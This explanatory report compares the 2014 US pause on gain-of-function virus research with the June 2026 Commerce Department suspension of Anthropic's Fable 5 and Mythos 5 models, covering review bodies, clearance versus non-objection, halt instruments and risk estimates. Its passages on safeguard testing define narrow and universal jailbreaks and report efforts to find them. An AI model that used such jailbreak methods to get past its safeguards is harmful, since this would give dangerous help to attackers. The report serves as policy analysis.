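# Suspending Dual-Use Research and AI Models After Government Safety Review

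## What does a government safety review settle?

Governments fund, test and license work that can both protect and harm people, and they sometimes stop it after letting it go ahead. Most of the evidence on why comes from two American cases. For years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, paid for experiments that altered dangerous viruses to learn what would make them spread. On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The halt lasted until December 2017, when a new review process replaced it.

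On June 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. US and British government testers had already helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30.

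In both cases the government seems to have changed its mind, but whether it did depends on what it had first decided, which in the AI case was very little.

### Why the same result helps both sides

A dual-use capability is knowledge, a technique or a tool that serves both protective and harmful ends, such as finding flaws in software. Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into a fixed stretch of memory without checking its length. Someone who notices this in the code learns where the flaw is and what input triggers it. The program's maker needs both facts to write a repair, and an attacker needs them to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into a machine. Their work is identical up to that point, and what happens next depends largely on who found the flaw first and how fast users install the repair. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which test AI models for their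 governments, drew the same lesson from their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They added that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on factors outside the model.

The virus experiments have the same structure. Akst recalled in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two groups made headlines in 2012 by giving H5N1 bird flu the ability to spread between ferrets through the air. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case ones that could make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. A surveillance laboratory can use a list of the mutations responsible to recognize dangerous wild strains, but an attacker can use the same list to engineer the virus.

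A reviewer therefore can't tell safe work from dangerous work by looking at the result alone. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5, for example, block requests to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic classes as ambiguous, as well as requests to build a chain of exploits, which it classes as harmful. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and Anthropic accepts that the blocking will frustrate legitimate users.

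### Who does the reviewing

Seven bodies recur, with very different powers:

- NIH decides which experiments receive its grants and contracts.
- The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use life science. It cannot fund or forbid anything.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes research policy for the funding agencies, and announced the 2014 pause together with the health department.
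- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models by agreement with their developers. It began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as the trade outlet MeriTalk recounted.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, does similar testing from inside a British ministry.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, gained a formal part in AI review in June 2026. Its director now determines which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
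- The Commerce Department decides, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which exports of civilian technology need a license. CAISI also belongs to this department.

### Measuring, testing, advising, deciding

"Review" covers four activities that settle different questions. One is measuring what a capability can do. In the o1 test, the American institute gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking puzzles from public competitions and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, including some of its own. o1 matched the best comparison model on apprentice-grade tasks, at 46 percent each, but did worse on easier ones, at 79 percent compared with 90 percent. Results like these help in judging marginal risk, the harm a capability adds beyond what people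 could already do by other means.

Government safety reviews do not settle whether to release a model. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat their test results for o1 as a sign that it was "safe or appropriate for release". The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, explains that developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine the underlying abilities thoroughly. A capability test may therefore examine a version of the model that customers will never use.

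To test safeguards, evaluators try to get a model to do what those safeguards should block. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks unlock only a few harmful tasks, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic's June 12 response to the order, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), reports that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours on testing without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a much better result than the AI Safety Institute (2024) got from earlier models, whose safeguards failed immediately under basic prompting. But it doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find one eventually.

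Reviewers may also advise others who make the decision. In 2014 the US government asked NSABB to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work and send recommendations to the health secretary, the NIH director and other agency heads, who would then set policy. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, gives developers feedback but says it is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It has since explained that it considers the science too young for outside evaluations to work as certificates.

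An official with authority makes a decision by ruling on whether something may proceed and putting that ruling on record. Under the 2014 pause, the head of a funding agency could exempt an experiment by determining in writing that public health or national security urgently required it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26, 2026, that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 and that listed organisations no longer needed a license.

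### Clearance and non-objection

A clearance is a recorded decision, by a reviewer with authority, that something may proceed. Measurements, safeguard tests and advice can inform a clearance but are not clearances themselves, because the people who produce them have no power to permit or refuse. Someone is accountable for a clearance, and a later halt plainly contradicts it.

Non-objection is weaker than approval. It means that a government knows of something, or has tested it, and has not tried to stop it. From outside, the two look alike because in both cases officials examine a model, the developer launches it, and nobody intervenes. But officials may stay silent because the tests satisfied them, because they lack the power to object, or because the office that would have objected never saw the results.

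All three were possible in June 2026. A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, that part of the order could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. So when Fable 5 launched on June 9, the framework did not yet exist, and even if it had, it would not have required developers to get permission. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to multiple sources, the government had made clear to Anthropic that the launch would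 be the new order's first test case. Anthropic's June 12 statement cited the joint testing but did not claim government approval.

Talk of approval came later, when the controls ended on June 30 and Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It was still unclear whose approval counted. A day earlier, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) had reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed it, S&P Global (2026) reported. One office's silence evidently did not prevent another from acting, even though the government's main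 AI testers and the officials who stopped the model work in the same department.

The 2014 case is different because the government had already judged the risks acceptable when it funded the work. In its questions and answers on the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that accidents at federal laboratories had made it reassess the risk and benefit calculation "underpinning funding decisions". Both episodes are reversals in the broad sense that they halted something an earlier review had let proceed, but only the 2014 pause reversed a clearance.

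The government's silence in June 2026 was not consent, because no rule set a deadline after which silence would count as consent. A developer could fairly call this distinction legalistic, since a company that hands over its model for weeks, hears no objection and launches has some reason to rely on the silence, and its customers have more. That is a good argument for better rules, such as a deadline of this kind.

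### Who a halt binds, and what ends it

The words for stopping something are just as easy to confuse.

| Instrument | Who must obey | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Those who control the work or its money; others may get only a request | Completion of a review or a new policy |
| Suspension | Whoever runs a project or sells a product already under way | The authority lifts it, often after a fix |
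| Recall | The maker or seller, who has to take a product back from users | The maker repairs, replaces or withdraws the product |
| Funding condition | Anyone who takes the money, for as long as they take it | The funding ends, or the funder drops the condition |
| License requirement | Anyone under the rule who wants to make a certain kind of transaction | A license for that transaction, an exemption, or repeal of the rule |

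The 2014 US research pause combined binding and voluntary terms. It bound the federal agencies that fund research. For work already under way, contractors had to stop, while scientists on grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The government could only encourage privately funded laboratories to join. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be covered, which fits the Congressional Research Service's description of the measure as affecting a small portion of federal research. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, ideally within a year, but that took more than three years.

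Legally, the June order was a license requirement. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it took the form of an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license. The letter bound only Anthropic. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and applied "until further notice", with a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic could still have served Americans under the order, but in practice the requirement worked as a worldwide suspension. Anthropic objected that the discovery of one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model". The suspension ended in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes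 a June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 only, which covered selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted for four more days. The suspension had no stated end but was over in 18 days, so a clear exit condition evidently doesn't guarantee a quick exit.

Officials can also get a halt without any of these instruments. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

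### What a government can take back

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, stayed with the company and its hosts. Customers only sent text to Anthropic's service and got text back. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer cannot stop those copies. The halt on Fable 5 therefore did not affect the open-weight models that Chinese developers were releasing at the time, which Axios described as rivals to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8.

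Even for a hosted model, suspending access only partly undoes the release. Users keep the answers they have already received, and a rival can train its own model on a large enough collection of them, a practice called distillation. Suspension also harms defenders. Axios reported that the loss of the two models had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies.

The same distinction applies to research. A government can withhold next year's grant, but it cannot unpublish a paper. The 2014 pause applied to new funding, so the two ferret studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2012 remained available. A review of papers or downloadable weights must therefore provide nearly all of its protection before publication. Officials can stop a grant or hosted model after it starts, which also makes it tempting to postpone the real decision until after launch.

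These are the main dates through the summer of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | NSABB recommends that journals withhold key details of the two H5N1 ferret studies |
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers begin a voluntary moratorium, which lasts a year |
| March 2012 | NSABB reviews revised manuscripts and supports publication |
| October 2014 | The US government pauses new funding for selected gain-of-function studies |
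| December 2017 | The health department adopts the P3CO framework, a review before funding of research expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens; the pause ends |
| May 2024 | The White House science office issues a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research, to take effect a year later |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
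| May 2025 | President Trump orders a new halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another policy |
| May 2026 | CAISI adds agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having completed more than 40 evaluations |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary review of frontier AI models |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes the license requirement; Anthropic shuts off both models |
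| June 26, 2026 | The department exempts selected users of Mythos 5 |
| June 30, 2026 | The department lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day |
| August 1, 2026 | Deadline for the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 |

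## Why did the United States pause gain-of-function research in 2014?

The immediate cause of the pause was a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, which made officials doubt how safely anyone could handle dangerous viruses. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they led officials to halt it because scientists and officials had already spent three years arguing over two bird flu experiments. That argument had produced a review process, but only a handful of projects ever went through it.

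### Two experiments and a change of advice

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. NIH had funded the work, its director noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012).

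Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board thought the answer was important enough to publish but feared that the details would let others build such a virus. In late 2011 it advised *Science* and *Nature* to print the papers without some of those details.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop any experiment likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. They still defended the work as safe and important, and said the pause would give everyone time to look for solutions (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They later extended the pause to a year.

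Meanwhile, at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and afterwards they rewrote both papers. When NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, it had the revised papers, unpublished field data on the virus, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further corrections.

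The majority thought that the mutations in the revised papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so an attacker could not use them right away. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help laboratories spot dangerous strains in birds and people, and worried that if the United States held back useful findings, it would lose the cooperation of countries where the virus was spreading. Kawaoka believed that a better understanding of the work's public health value had influenced the board. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he recalled explaining to the board how few mutations circulating viruses still needed.

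The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's data, that his altered viruses were about as dangerous as the original strain. They thought the paper would help someone misuse the viruses in the near term, and they doubted its benefit because existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the results showed, and a clearer publication rule would not have settled that.

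This reversed the board's earlier advice, which had been about different papers. All 18 voting members agreed that better policy was needed. The board thought reviewers should catch dual-use problems early in a project, well before anyone submits a manuscript, and noted that no guidelines existed for deciding whether such flu experiments should be done.

### The 2013 review of H5N1 proposals

The White House had just issued a general policy on dual-use research, which covered 15 dangerous agents and seven kinds of experimental effect. It would have applied to the ferret studies, but as Epstein points out, it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research whose worst outcome would be much less severe. In February 2013, the health department added a stricter process for proposals that reviewers could reasonably expect to yield H5N1 viruses able to spread among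 mammals by respiratory droplets. Patterson and colleagues described the process in *Science* that March. In August, the department extended it to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun to kill people in China.

Under this framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project first weighed its risks and benefits, then passed it up to a review group at department level that could draw on experts in law, ethics, security and public health. If the group refused, the agency could not fund the project. If it approved, the agency could fund the project but did not have to. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, lists seven criteria, all of which a proposal had to meet:

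1. The virus could arise through natural evolution.
2. The scientific question matters greatly to public health.
3. No feasible method would answer the question at less risk.
4. The researchers can adequately control the risk of accidents to staff and the public.
5. They can adequately control the risk of theft or misuse.
6. They expect to share the results widely.
7. The type of funding allows proper oversight of the work and of how it is communicated.

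Epstein considers the first criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would almost certainly never arise in nature, preparing for it has little value, and the research itself becomes the most likely source of an outbreak. The sixth criterion seems to settle whether the department should fund work that it could not openly communicate, a question NIH had raised in *Proposed Framework on HPAI H5N1 GOF Research*, its slides on the draft. No criterion required the benefits to exceed the risks, although the accompanying text included an instruction for assessors to consider whether they did.

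Approval under this process was a full clearance, but the group met in private, so outsiders could not easily judge how well the process worked.

### From laboratory accidents to a research halt

In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported several safety failures. Laboratory staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated. Someone found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. Workers had also contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with H5N1. The government told its life science laboratories to stop and review their safety procedures.

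Scientists disagreed about whether to curtail gain-of-function research. The Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits quantitatively and objectively and compared the work with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential, that laboratories could do it safely, and that its unpredictable results made the risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

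The White House took the first view, at least temporarily. Andrew Hebbeler of its science office told NSABB on October 22 that the idea of a pause had come up amid the accidents, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014). Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist on the board, objected that such mistakes could happen in any laboratory that handles pathogens, and worried that the government was singling out gain-of-function studies for a problem they had not caused.

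Kanabrocki was right about the cause, but an accident matters more when the virus involved could start a pandemic. At the same meeting, Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used CDC data to estimate a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a staff infection in a high-containment laboratory. Models suggested a 5 to 60 percent chance that one flu-like infection would spread. Multiplying these gives a chance of a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory does such work.

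Lipsitch estimated the deaths by multiplying a world population of 7 billion by the share of people a pandemic would infect (24 to 38 percent) and the share of those infected who would die (from 1 percent for a much weakened virus to 60 percent for natural H5N1). The minutes report 2 million to 140 million deaths, but these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Even 17 million deaths would imply about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

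The inputs are open to challenge. The infection rate describes high-containment laboratories in general, and flu laboratories often take extra precautions, though Lipsitch noted that the CDC data also missed some infections. The 60 percent death rate assumes that an airborne strain would stay as lethal as the natural one, and in 2012 most NSABB members had doubted that the ferret viruses would. Stephen Eubank, who models epidemics at Virginia Tech, asked whether one more pandemic every 10,000 years makes much difference if nature produces a flu pandemic every 30 years or so. Lipsitch disputed the 30 years and said the work should instead be compared with other flu research that the same money could fund. Eubank's 10,000 years was also based on the low estimate of risk for a single laboratory. By Lipsitch's numbers, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance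 of causing a pandemic.

### What the pause covered

The pause covered much more research than the 2013 framework. It halted new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more able to cause disease in mammals by the respiratory route. The U.S. Government specified that this meant any influenza virus, including mild strains. The pause did not cover computer models, experiments on isolated genes, or tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous.

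| | 2013 framework | 2014 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | H5N1 and, from August 2013, H7N9 | All influenza viruses, SARS, MERS |
| Expected result | Spread among mammals by respiratory droplets | More transmissible or more harmful in mammals by the respiratory route |
| Funders | Health department agencies | All federal agencies |
| Effect | Extra review before funding | No new funding without an exception |

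The second row is largely why the pause was so broad. The pause covered experiments that made a virus more harmful to mice, even if nobody expected the virus to spread more easily.

The government asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily, but NIH ruled out continuation funding in its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). A grantee who declined to pause could keep spending the current award but would not receive the next instalment. According to the government, its letters notified researchers of the pause and asked them to assess whether it applied to their projects, but scientists interviewed for KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) called them "cease-and-desist" letters.

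### How many projects stopped, and which had clearance

NIH's first count of 18 affected projects was provisional. When the pause ended in December 2017, Collins said that it had stopped 21 proposed studies and that NIH had later funded 10 of them through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 may not have been stopped for the full three years. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which handled these grants for NIH, at first read the pause broadly and stopped more projects than it finally judged to be covered, according to NSABB. NIH's notice also let researchers redirect a proposal towards experiments outside the pause.

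An agency head could exempt research only if it was *urgently* necessary. Epstein explains that necessary but less urgent work had to wait for the new policy. At NIH, a request went from the program officer to an internal committee, then to the NIAID director's office, and finally to the NIH director. NIAID considered the work's purpose, whether treatments or vaccines existed, whether there were other ways to do the work, what would be lost without it, and what oversight was in place. The first cases under consideration were animal models of MERS and SARS, which researchers needed to test drugs and vaccines, a NIAID official said in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for November 25.

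Other agencies decided for themselves whether the pause covered their work. A CDC official told the board that an internal committee had placed the agency's vaccine and antiviral resistance projects outside the pause. The Agriculture Department said its bird flu studies were exempt because it did them in poultry, usually without putting the viruses into mammals. These experiments may have differed from the ones NIH stopped, but university researchers were complaining at the time that the pause applied to their vaccine and antiviral work, and Lipsitch questioned the CDC's reasoning at the meeting.

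Only a few of the stopped projects can have already passed the 2013 review. Its framework covered just H5N1 and H7N9, so no project on MERS, SARS or any other flu strain could have gone through it. NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* describes it as a process for newly submitted proposals, which would exclude many older grants. By May 2016 the department had reviewed only a handful of projects under it.

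The pause seems to have suspended approvals that two researchers already had. Kawaoka told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that the government had approved his further H5N1 transmission studies and that he would now have to pause them. Scientific American reported that Fouchier's proposals on H5 and H7 bird flu had also been approved before the pause put them on hold. Neither report mentions the 2013 framework, but the approvals were probably made under it, because after February 2013 the health department could not fund a new H5N1 proposal of this kind without such approval.

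The pause thus reversed ordinary funding decisions for most projects and a special safety clearance for perhaps two to five. Pausing those few is harder to justify. Reviewers had already asked whether the researchers could control the risk of accidents, and in 2012 NSABB had found that both teams worked under rigorous safety conditions. The accidents that changed officials' minds happened in other laboratories. They were evidence that even well-regarded institutions make mistakes, which was a reason to doubt all such approvals, but they were little evidence about either team in particular. Kawaoka pointed out that new rules had followed the first moratorium and wrote that he did not know what else was needed.

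### What the pause cost

The clearest loss was in work on MERS, which was then causing an outbreak in the Middle East. Researchers had no mouse or other small animal in which to test treatments. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIAID, had developed a mouse model for SARS by adapting the virus until it made mice sicker, and she wanted to do the same for MERS. This would make the MERS virus more harmful to a mammal, so the pause covered the work. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland told NSABB that this was potentially the worst time to stop.

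Flu researchers had more complaints. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, whose hospital in Memphis helps the World Health Organization track flu, said NIH had sent her a letter telling her to stop projects that included monitoring circulating viruses. She said the pause also blocked studies of how flu viruses escape vaccines, which researchers need to design better ones. Kawaoka had suspended work on a high-yield H5N1 strain for vaccine production, which grew more than ten times better than the natural virus but was slightly more harmful to mice. Bill Sheridan, the chief medical officer of the drug company BioCryst, warned that antiviral development would halt if the pause covered tests that deliberately produce drug-resistant viruses.

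Some of these harms were short-lived. By late November NIAID had written to all the researchers who got the first letters to say that it did not mean to stop surveillance or routine study of natural viruses, and it was already considering exceptions for the animal models. The damage from uncertainty is harder to measure. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who opposed any moratorium, said that research cannot shut down and reopen like a factory, because people leave the field or drop their studies. Mark Denison, who studies coronaviruses at Vanderbilt, said that although few projects were affected, the effect on each laboratory was large. Hebbeler accepted that the pause did harm, but thought the risks exposed by the accidents counterbalanced it.

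### What its defenders wanted from it

Lipsitch called the halt long overdue, though he would have preferred the government to weigh risks and benefits before the experiments began. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security center at the University of Pittsburgh, worried about precedent. He said that without international rules, hundreds of institutions might be doing this research within a few years.

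Critics also doubted that the research was as useful as its supporters claimed. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, who had just left NSABB, said that a strain identified by the ferret research had turned up in at least one patient in Cambodia and that no drug company had shown interest in making a vaccine against it. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research had polled vaccine manufacturers, and all who replied saw no advantage in gain-of-function work, though the minutes don't record how many replied. Schultz-Cherry answered that the research helps decide which of many animal strains deserve candidate vaccines, which cost $50,000 each. This is a real benefit, but a poll of manufacturers could easily miss it because others choose the strains.

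The two sides disagreed less about the scope of the pause than the public argument suggested. Lipsitch called the interruption of surveillance an overreach and thought the pause should focus on transmissibility rather than harmfulness alone. Inglesby also wanted a narrower definition if the existing one covered surveillance and antiviral development. Their disagreement with Casadevall and Kawaoka was mostly about the small group of experiments designed to make lethal viruses spread.

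The pause led to the assessment that the Cambridge Working Group had asked for. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. The next month, NSABB's working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, that existing policies did not cover all of it, and that some studies should not go ahead whatever the precautions, because their benefits could not justify the risks. It defined the subset as work that could create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whereas the pause had stopped work that increased either property in mammals. Under that definition, a MERS virus adapted to mice would probably not have needed extra review unless it was also likely to spread easily among people.

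The government planned to spend six months on deliberations and three more writing a policy. Paul Duprex, a Boston University virologist who opposed the pause, thought in 2014 that the process was at least reasonable because it had a time limit. But the deliberations took 19 months. The White House science office issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department took most of that year to turn it into the P3CO framework, which ended the pause.

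## Was the review that replaced the pause applied consistently?

The P3CO framework replaced a blanket halt with a review of individual proposals. The pause had stopped 21 projects, but over the next seven years the new panel reviewed only four. Its advice on those four was fairly consistent, as far as outsiders can tell. But the panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and the agencies had no common standard for what to send. The best-documented project that NIH did not send was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, for research on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH handled that grant unevenly from 2016 on.

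### What the deliberations produced

NIH commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis to inform the new policy, according to NSABB's draft report.

Rocco Casagrande led the eight-month Gryphon study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). It included a numerical estimate of the risk of accidents, a partly numerical estimate of the risk of theft and misuse, and an assessment of benefits. It compared research on altered viruses with research on natural ones to assess how much risk the alterations add. Gryphon concluded that most alterations add little, while a few, mainly those that help a virus spread, could add a lot.

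Gryphon had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and how often a mistake infects someone, to predict the number of infections. It had to borrow some error rates from other industries, which left its accident estimates open to criticism. Much of that uncertainty cancels out when an altered virus is compared with the natural one. If an infection with the altered virus is five times as likely to start a pandemic, and that pandemic would kill twice as many people, the altered virus carries ten times the expected deaths, whether workers infect themselves once in 50 years or once in 500.

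A funder still needs to know the absolute risk, because a tenfold increase may be worth accepting if the original risk is negligible but not if it is serious. Lipsitch had tried to estimate the absolute risk in 2014, and Gryphon's method could not settle the argument about it.

The result also depends on which natural virus serves as the baseline. At a National Academies meeting in March 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu strain. An airborne H5N1 virus looks far riskier than natural H5N1, which does not spread between people, but much less exceptional next to the 1918 virus, which does.

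Critics had little time to check any of this before NSABB discussed it. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to review a thousand-page document, so he examined only the chapter on accidents.

Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, wrote the ethical analysis. He proposed principles such as proportionality between risks and benefits, keeping risks as low as possible, fairness in who bears the risks, and democratic governance. He treated these as matters of degree, so the better a study satisfied them, the more acceptable it would be. The government later chose a stricter approach, requiring a project to meet every criterion on a list.

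NSABB gave its final advice in May 2016. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the board made three main recommendations. The small subset of research that the board thought needed extra oversight should get a multidisciplinary review before funding. An advisory body designed for transparency and public engagement should help evaluate the policy. The government should also consider ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. The framework introduced the review but did not cover privately funded research, and its lack of transparency soon became the main complaint.

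### How the new review worked

The *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), from the US health department (HHS), defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is probably highly transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread among people, and also probably highly virulent. An *enhanced* one is created by increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Unlike the pause, this definition covered any kind of pathogen, but it was narrower because the resulting organism had to be dangerous to humans in both respects.

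The department left out three kinds of work:

- naturally occurring pathogens, however dangerous;
- surveillance, including sampling and genetic sequencing;
- work on developing and producing vaccines, such as making strains that grow quickly.

These exclusions addressed some of the 2014 complaints. Under the new rules, Schultz-Cherry could monitor circulating flu viruses without a special review, and Kawaoka could make high-yield vaccine strains.

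A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review at the funding agency. If the agency then judged that the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to the department with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The panel could not start a review itself.

The panel was supposed to cover ten fields, including biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics, public health and the development of drugs and vaccines. Its chair chose the members, and a senior health official confirmed them. They judged each project by eight criteria:

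1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No equally effective method would answer the question at less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. They expect to communicate the results responsibly.
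7. The type of funding allows the government to manage risks throughout the work.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The third criterion weighs benefits against risks, which no criterion in the 2013 rules for H5N1 did. The second replaced the old requirement that the virus could arise through natural evolution, and has a similar purpose but leaves more to judgment.

The panel could find a project acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers changed some experiments or added safeguards. If a project failed any criterion, the panel had to advise against funding it, but this advice was not binding. Under the 2013 process, a refusal by the department's review group prevented the agency from funding the work. Officials told GAO that the National Security Council had since decided that only the funding agency has the authority to make awards and set their conditions. The new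 process covered more pathogens than the 2013 one but gave its reviewers less power.

### The four projects

The department's preparedness office lists the reviews in ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Referred | Project | Panel's advice | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
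| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centers | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The two projects the panel reviewed in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 and received funding. The pause then stopped their gain-of-function experiments, and the researchers redirected the funds to other work. The panel found that no equally effective and safer method existed, and recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIAID wrote the changes into the awards, and GAO found the conditions for both projects consistent with the panel's advice.

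These decisions look procedurally sound. The government had stopped the experiments because of doubts about safety, and it let them resume under new conditions after a review of those particular experiments. In pausing them, the government had not claimed to find anything wrong with either project, so approving them again did not contradict the pause.

The government's secrecy was harder to defend. The public learned from the journal *Science* in February 2019 that Kawaoka's and Fouchier's bird flu studies could resume. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the government had not explained why it approved experiments that could put the whole world at risk. They wanted it to publish each review before the work began and to make senior officials sign the approvals.

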